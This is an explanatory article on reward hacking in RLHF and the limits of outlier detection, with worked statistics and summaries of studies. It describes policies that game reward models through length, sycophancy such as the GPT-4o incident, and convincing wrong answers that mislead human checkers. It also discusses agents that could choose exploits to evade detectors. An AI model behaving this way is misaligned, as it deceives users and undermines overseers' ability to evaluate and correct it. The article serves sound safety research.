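# Reward hacking that outlier detection cannot catch

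## Reward models, reward hacking and outlier detectors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people like. People compare pairs of responses, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The scores are imperfect, so training can also favour responses that score well without being good, which is usually called reward hacking. An obvious safeguard is to look for responses that seem abnormal. Statisticians have worked on formal tools for this, called outlier detectors, for about two hundred years.

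### The training pipeline

Most later work follows the three-stage version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is called the SFT model.

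People judge answers in the second stage instead of writing them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than composing an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. Somebody asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

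A reward model turns many such choices into a number for each response. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means maximizing the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. In practice, the reward model is a language model with its final layer removed. It converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers called features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and computes the reward from those.

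The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any predicted choice, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to pick a zero point by hand, and they set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

A comparison also doesn't show why the rater preferred one answer. The answer about Ramaphosa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and any of these properties could have decided the rater's choice. Collecting more pairs helps, up to a point. At OpenAI, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a test that split them into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other people with 69.6% accuracy. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another,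 but they are averages over ordinary pairs, so a reward model could still make consistent errors on particular kinds of response.

In the third stage the SFT model becomes the starting point for reinforcement learning. The model under training, now called the policy, writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and responses, is

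r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the SFT model. The first term is the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the SFT model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model gets a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", so overoptimization was already a known problem.

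Some newer variants get the score from an AI judge instead of human raters, and others get it from programmatic checks such as unit tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of them share one weakness, since each optimizes a simplified stand-in for what the developers want.

### Reward hacking

Developers want the proxy reward to measure a response's true value, meaning its actual quality. Nobody observes this value directly during training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls this true reward an idealization and notes that researchers approximate it with expert review or independently written tests, which have their own faults.

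Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A pair of reward functions, one a proxy and the other the true reward, is hackable relative to a set of policies if moving from some policy in the set to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

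Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 while its true reward falls to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, provided the robot always follows a fixed plan.

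Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. One that cleans just the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. A language model is a randomized policy, and no reward model fitted to noisy comparisons will reproduce the true ranking exactly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They also caution that hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, and training may never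 make that change.

Researchers disagree about how far the true value must fall, if at all, for a policy to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term only when a policy's true reward ends up below that of the base policy it started from. By that standard, a training run that improves and then loses half its gains is not reward hacking. Wahi would also include cases where quality stays the same, and gives an example from a production system. A revised prompt adopted the vocabulary an AI judge favoured, which raised the share of outputs whose rationales passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The broader definition is more practical for detection, since a developer would want to know about that case. Reward hacking here therefore means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true value flat or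 lower it. An exploit is a response, or a feature of responses, whose proxy reward exceeds what its true value warrants.

The exploits that Wang and colleagues list range from mild ones (padding, flattery, an authoritative tone and decorative formatting) to agents rewriting the tests meant to check their work. An extra paragraph of reassurance is far less unusual than a rewritten test file.

### The parts of an outlier detector

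*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, normal data follow a probability distribution, and an anomaly is any point where the density of that distribution falls below a cutoff. Nobody knows the true distribution of normal responses, so a working detector has to use a substitute built from four parts.

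- **A baseline**: the set of responses that the detector treats as normal. In RLHF this could be a sample from the SFT model, a collection of human-written answers, or the policy's own recent output.
- **A score**: a number for how far a response lies from the baseline.
- **A threshold**: the score at which a response counts as abnormal.
- **A decision**: what happens next. An engineer might read the response, drop it from training, lower its reward or halt the run.

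The simplest score is the z-score. For a measurement x, with m and s the mean and standard deviation of the baseline,

z = (x − m) / s

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a manual for quality-control engineers, give a made-up sample that shows it at work. Nineteen of twenty readings lie between 7.36 and 7.92, and the last is 17.64. With the nineteen as the baseline, 17.64 has a z-score of about 59. With all twenty as the baseline the z-score drops to 4.2, because the odd reading has dragged the mean towards itself and inflated the standard deviation. (When this effect is strong enough to hide an outlier altogether, statisticians speak of masking.)

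A common threshold is 3. If scores follow a normal distribution, a single good reading exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, but Iglewicz and Hoaglin show that the largest of 40 good readings does so about 5% of the time, and the largest of 100 almost 13%. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, so with one response to each, about 42 good responses would exceed 3 by chance. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more anomalies. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) describes a common way to set the threshold from the share of anomalies in the data. If 2% of the points are anomalous, the detector flags the 2% with the most extreme scores. A developer looking for reward hacking does not know that share.

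Responses have many measurable features at once, and the features move together. The Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to this case. If x is the list of features, μ the baseline's mean and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, then

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

With a single feature, this distance is the absolute value of the z-score. Suppose there are two features, response length and number of bullet points, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, with a correlation of 0.9. A response that is 2 standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of only about 2.1, because long responses tend to have many bullets. An equally long response with a bullet count 2 standard deviations below the mean has a distance of about 8.9, even though each feature on its own is no further from its mean than in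 the first response. Distances also grow with the number of features. For normally distributed data, the average squared distance equals the number of features, so with 4,096 features a typical response has a distance of about 64, and the threshold has to be raised to match.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. For example, if two exploits score 5 and 3, and three honest responses score 1, 2 and 4, the exploit scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Chance is 50%. Because AUROC does not depend on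 a particular threshold, a high value does not show that anyone could have chosen a good one in advance. AUROC also does not depend on how common bad cases are among those tested, provided the baseline stays fixed.

A detector can fail because of the features it uses. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features. Distance from the training features does not measure membership of the training distribution, and Li and colleagues regard this mismatch as a flaw in the whole approach that better scoring rules will not fix. Reward models may have the same problem, because they learn features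 that help predict human choices, and an exploit may well share those features with good answers.

### Unusual, moved, or bad

Iglewicz and Hoaglin ask the reader to suppose that an investigation uncovers four faulty readings in the sample of twenty, all from the same wrong setting on the instrument. One of the four is 17.64, but the other three lie among the ordinary values, which are all within about 2.1 standard deviations of the mean. A detector with a threshold of 3 works as designed on these data but finds only one of the four errors.

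Detecting a shift in the distribution of responses requires comparing two whole samples, rather than checking whether each response is unusual. Suppose training raises some feature of every response by half a standard deviation. The share of responses above the threshold of 3 rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, so an inspector checking them one at a time would still pass more than 99% of them. But the average of 1,000 responses would be almost 16 standard errors above its old value, which is too large a shift to be chance. Ruff and colleagues call the general case a group anomaly, meaning a set of points that is abnormal as a set although each member may be normal alone.

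Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) reported the reverse limitation in *Failing Loudly*, which compared methods for detecting shifts in image data. Their framework could not decide whether a given sample was in or out of distribution. At best, it could rank the samples that looked most typical of the new data.

Neither kind of test shows whether a change is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift all the time, often harmlessly. Finding out whether a shift damages a model's accuracy requires correct labels for at least some of the new data. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor on this principle in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). It is meant to raise an alarm only when the error rate rises materially. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang,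 Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost of labelling by having a model label most of the data and using a small set of true labels to correct that model's bias. They keep some true labels because methods that use none rely on assumptions that are hard to validate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes one such method, which trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. In RLHF, the developer already has to trust a learned judge of quality, and this method would require trusting another.

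A shift in a model's output distribution is especially weak evidence of a problem in RLHF, because RLHF is meant to shift that distribution. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, and that improvement was a departure from the baseline. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the baseline, and it can be the same whether the policy has learned to answer the question or to flatter the person asking.

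An outlier detector directly addresses the first of these questions. To use it to answer the third, a developer has to assume that exploits are rare and look different from good responses. Classical tests have such assumptions built in. Grubbs' test, one of the best known, allows for only two possibilities, no outliers or exactly one, according to *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. That assumption may hold for a stray instrument reading. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including exploits, so exploits may not stay rare.

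## How optimization changes the distribution of responses

Because of the KL penalty, the best policy reinforcement learning can reach has a simple formula, which shows where the extra reward comes from. If the scores of ordinary responses follow a bell curve, the extra reward comes from a modest shift in all of them, and few individual responses look strange. But if a handful of possible responses have enormous scores, the extra reward can come from those alone, and an inspector could easily pick them out.

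### The policy that training aims for

Written as a sum over all possible responses y to a single prompt, the training objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The products π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

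π*(y) = π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z, which does not depend on the policy, minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for π* as a Bayesian update, with the SFT model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

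Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. With β = 0.5, if one response scores 1 point more than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 7.4. The factor is the same whether the scores are −1 and 0 or 5 and 6, so tilting favours better-scoring responses all along the scale. A response with zero probability under the SFT model keeps zero probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response.

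Training only approximates π*, because developers stop it early and the algorithm may not find the optimum. The formula shows which direction training pushes the policy.

### When rewards are normally distributed

Suppose that the scores of the SFT model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies the density, which is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)² / 2σ²), by exp(r/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives

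exp( −(r − μ − σ²/β)² / 2σ² ) × constant

This is still a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation but a mean higher by σ²/β.

The KL divergence of this shift is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in average reward equals σ√(2 × KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if rewards are normal, no policy with the same KL divergence can gain more. The square root also fits RLHF experiments, where average reward grows roughly in line with √KL, which Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained in 2022.

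For a normally distributed reward, an even shift therefore raises the average by a given amount with the smallest KL penalty. If a policy instead gives 1% of its responses scores more than 10 standard deviations above the mean and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by about 0.1σ and the KL divergence is 0.48. An even shift with the same KL divergence raises the average by 0.98σ.

### A worked example: quality and length

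The shift becomes a problem when part of it goes into a feature that the reward model misjudges. Suppose that responses differ in quality q and length l, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions under the SFT model. Let

proxy reward = q + 0.8l

true value = q − l²

The reward model scores longer responses higher, as real reward models often do, but responses are actually best at the baseline's average length and get worse as they become longer or shorter.

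Let t = 1/β, so a larger t means stronger optimization. Tilting multiplies the density by exp(tq) and exp(0.8tl). This shifts the two features separately, moving mean quality to t and mean length to 0.8t, while both standard deviations stay at 1. The average of l² rises from 1 to 1 + 0.64t², so the average true value changes by t − 0.64t².

| t | KL divergence | Change in proxy reward | Change in true value | Mean length (standard deviations above baseline) | Responses within 3 standard deviations of baseline length |
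|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 0.78 | 0.50 | +1.28 | +0.39 | 0.63 | 99.1% |
| 1.56 | 2.00 | +2.56 | 0 | 1.25 | 96.0% |
| 2 | 3.28 | +3.28 | −0.56 | 1.60 | 91.9% |

True value peaks near t = 0.78, returns to its starting point at t = 1.56, and is 0.56 below the SFT model's at t = 2. By then, a length detector with a threshold of 3 would still pass about 92% of the policy's responses. The whole distribution has shifted by 1.6 standard deviations, and that shift causes the damage, so the reward hacking is not confined to any particular subset of responses. This is a smooth exploit, meaning a modest shift across many responses that leaves few of them looking unusual.

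Other detectors do not solve the problem. A detector based on the proxy reward instead of length would flag about a third of responses at t = 2, but it would flag exactly as many from a policy optimized to the same KL divergence using a perfect reward model with normally distributed scores. A test on the average length of 1,000 responses would detect the shift at t = 2, but it would also raise an alarm at t = 0.78, where the policy performs best.

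The good and bad parts of the run differ in how proxy reward relates to true value. Under tilting, as t rises, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true value among the current policy's responses. This holds for any rewards, not only normal ones. In the example, this covariance is 1 − 1.28t. The correlation between the two is about +0.45 under the SFT model and falls to zero when average true value peaks. By t = 2 it is about −0.33, so the policy's higher-scoring responses tend to be worse. An outlier detector cannot compute this correlation because it has no measure of true value.

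### Measured overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

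With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b that vary with the reward model and the method, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The quality and length example has exactly this form, with a ≈ 1.10 and b ≈ 0.78. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they had settled on using n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

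Larger reward models withstood more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Changing the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence alone does not measure how much overoptimization has taken place. Because the gold model was itself a reward model, the experiments could not measure any gap between its labels and what people want.

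Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula's logarithm may not mean much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward rises and then collapses under best-of-n.

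Besides the hump, Wahi lists other shapes that theory allows: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. A proxy that is too high by the same amount for every response does no harm. The covariance rule accounts for all of these shapes, since the curve rises or falls according to the sign of the covariance at each stage.

No single KL value is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective without a reference model. It found that a KL divergence that accompanied severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion.

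More preference data postpones the decline, but the gains come slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under both best-of-n and exponential tilting, the peak gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40% over the 500-fold increase in data. Collecting fresh comparisons between rounds of training also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank with each round, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

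In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, using language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. They rated policies on the Elo scale, which is calculated from pairwise contests. Policies ended training an average of 60 points below their peak if the judge gave its verdict directly, and 130 points below if it reasoned first. Within the range they tested, weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

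In one run, 94% of the stories at the checkpoint that the gold model rated highest shared the same opening line. That line may not be an exploit, since the gold model rated these stories highly, but no human checked them. If it is an exploit, a detector that uses the policy's own output as its baseline would treat the line as normal and might flag the 6% of stories that open differently.

### Heavy-tailed errors

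Optimization has a different effect if the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike normally distributed quantities. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the sum of true value and error, and analyzes what a KL penalty can guarantee when the error is heavy-tailed and when it is not.

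Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily higher average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof constructs it by raising the probability of rewards above a high level h to c/h, for some constant c, without changing the relative odds among the other rewards. These rare rewards add at least about c to the average, however high h is. The KL divergence is roughly (c/h) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding h. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than h, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as h increases.

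For example, suppose the probability that a response scores above x is 1/x³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such scores once in 100 responses raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses raises the average reward by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0024.

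By the second theorem, when tails are light, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, which vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. The third extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, which generate one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. So if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and a true value no better than the SFT model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

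A detector that checks each response separately would do well against these policies. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.15, 99 responses in 100 are the kind that the SFT model writes, and the remaining one has a score that the baseline reaches once in a billion tries. Removing that one response would also remove the gain. The only difficulty is that such responses can be rare. If only one response in 10,000 is like this, an inspector has to read many to find one. KL divergence, however, barely increases under these policies. In the quality and length example, by contrast, the KL divergence was large and there were few outliers.

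The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. They add that bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe but has a drawback when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

Light tails alone do not make optimization safe. The fourth theorem shows that true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but it assumes that true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and that true value has no upper bound. Two further theorems give similar results for a different procedure, which keeps only the responses that score above a high threshold. When errors are independent, true value falls back to its baseline average as the threshold rises if their tails are heavy, and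 grows without limit if their tails are light enough.

The weakest assumption is that error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, true value is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only responses within 1 standard deviation of the mean have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and stricter selection does not bring the average true value above 1. The quality and length example fails for a similar reason. Its error, 0.8l + l², is light-tailed but depends on length, which also lowers true value.

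### The tails of real reward models

Which case applies is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

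Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best sequence found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out more exploitable ones. A light-tailed reward also does not strictly imply light-tailed error, though they consider exceptions unlikely.

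If real reward models have light tails, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between error and true value, as in the length example. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy themselves. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which exaggerates the extremes but preserves the ranking of responses. When they optimized these rewards under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger, separate reward model rose and then collapsed. That score was much more stable when they replaced KL with Rényi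 divergence, which penalizes large increases in any response's probability more heavily. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, cannot reveal this danger, because it is the same for the original and transformed rewards.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The mechanisms differ in how easily a detector could spot their results.

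Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues show that if true value and noise are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any proxy gain is the variance of true value divided by the total variance. In the quality and length example, if length were harmless, this share would be 1/1.64, or 61%. The proxy would rise more than true value, but true value would never fall, and few responses would stand out.

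The effect of selection depends heavily on the tail of the noise. When the tail is heavy, the selected responses score high almost entirely because of noise, and their scores are conspicuous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines whether optimizing the measure too hard is useless or harmful.

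In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system to a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The relationship may really be different there, or the measure may have been too simple from the start. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their curves to extremal Goodhart and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers at any length.

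An outlier detector would sometimes catch this failure, as the name suggests, but the relationship between proxy reward and true value can start to fail near the baseline. In the worked example, true value starts to fall when the average proxy reward is only 1 standard deviation above its baseline and the average length is 0.63 standard deviations above its own.

Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization changes something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then make answers longer without adding information. Each answer's length may be ordinary, but it is unusual for an answer to be both long and uninformative. The Mahalanobis distance would pick up that combination if the detector had a good measure of informativeness, but developers with such a measure could have included it in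 the reward.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own that knows about the measure and works around it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart from the models they tested in 2022, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it. An agent that also knew about the detector could choose exploits that look normal. A policy can learn to do much the same without knowing about the detector if the detector's output is part of its reward.

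## Exploits that look ordinary and exploits that stand out

Many of the exploits that researchers have found in language models would go unnoticed among normal responses. For example, policies learn to write longer answers, agree with the user, or argue well for a wrong conclusion. Other exploits are obvious, such as an unreadable summary or a test score that no legitimate solution could reach. The same policies can also look normal on one measure and unusual on another.

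### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD). Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

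One study measured how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length alone by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the SFT model with the trained policy inside each bucket. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would score higher within the buckets. On WebGPT, the average rise within buckets was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, so only 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. This non-length share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from the two models had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% in a second run with a stronger KL penalty.

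Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack, and 64% on RLCD. They preferred a policy trained with the reward model to the SFT model about as often (58%, 58%, and 63%).

These raters may favour long answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT, the raters preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer on average than the length-trained policy's. They suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy trained to write more learns to be more descriptive. Some of the added length may therefore be useful.

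The reward models, however, gave length far too much weight. On WebGPT, the reward had a 0.72 correlation with length, while the model predicted human choices with only 61.5% accuracy. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation but lowered accuracy to 52.6%, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. Some reinforcement learning runs also included measures to limit length, such as a direct penalty. Some of these runs failed to train. The rest still produced longer answers than the SFT model and ended with a lower proxy reward than the standard run.

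Evaluators can share the bias toward longer answers. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) cites later work by Dubois and colleagues showing that length distorts automatic comparisons of chatbots. If a developer checks a policy with an AI judge, the judge may therefore rate the longer answers as an improvement.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model built for this task or a general one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the second, a coding model solved programming problems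 and earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest official tests. A pilot study had shown that people also check programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Nobody told them whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

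| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people making a simple right-or-wrong judgment did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

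Before reinforcement learning, wrong outputs were often easy to spot. An argument might start in favor of answer A and end in favor of answer B, and a faulty program typically failed the first test that a student wrote. After training, arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included persuasive invented evidence, such as statistics. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

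Training removed the oddities that an outlier detector might have used. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than chance. The trained model's faulty programs did have fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the original model's, but a developer would have needed a reason to check these simpler measures.

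### GPT-4o in April 2025

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and models can learn to give such answers, which researchers call sycophancy. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

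OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

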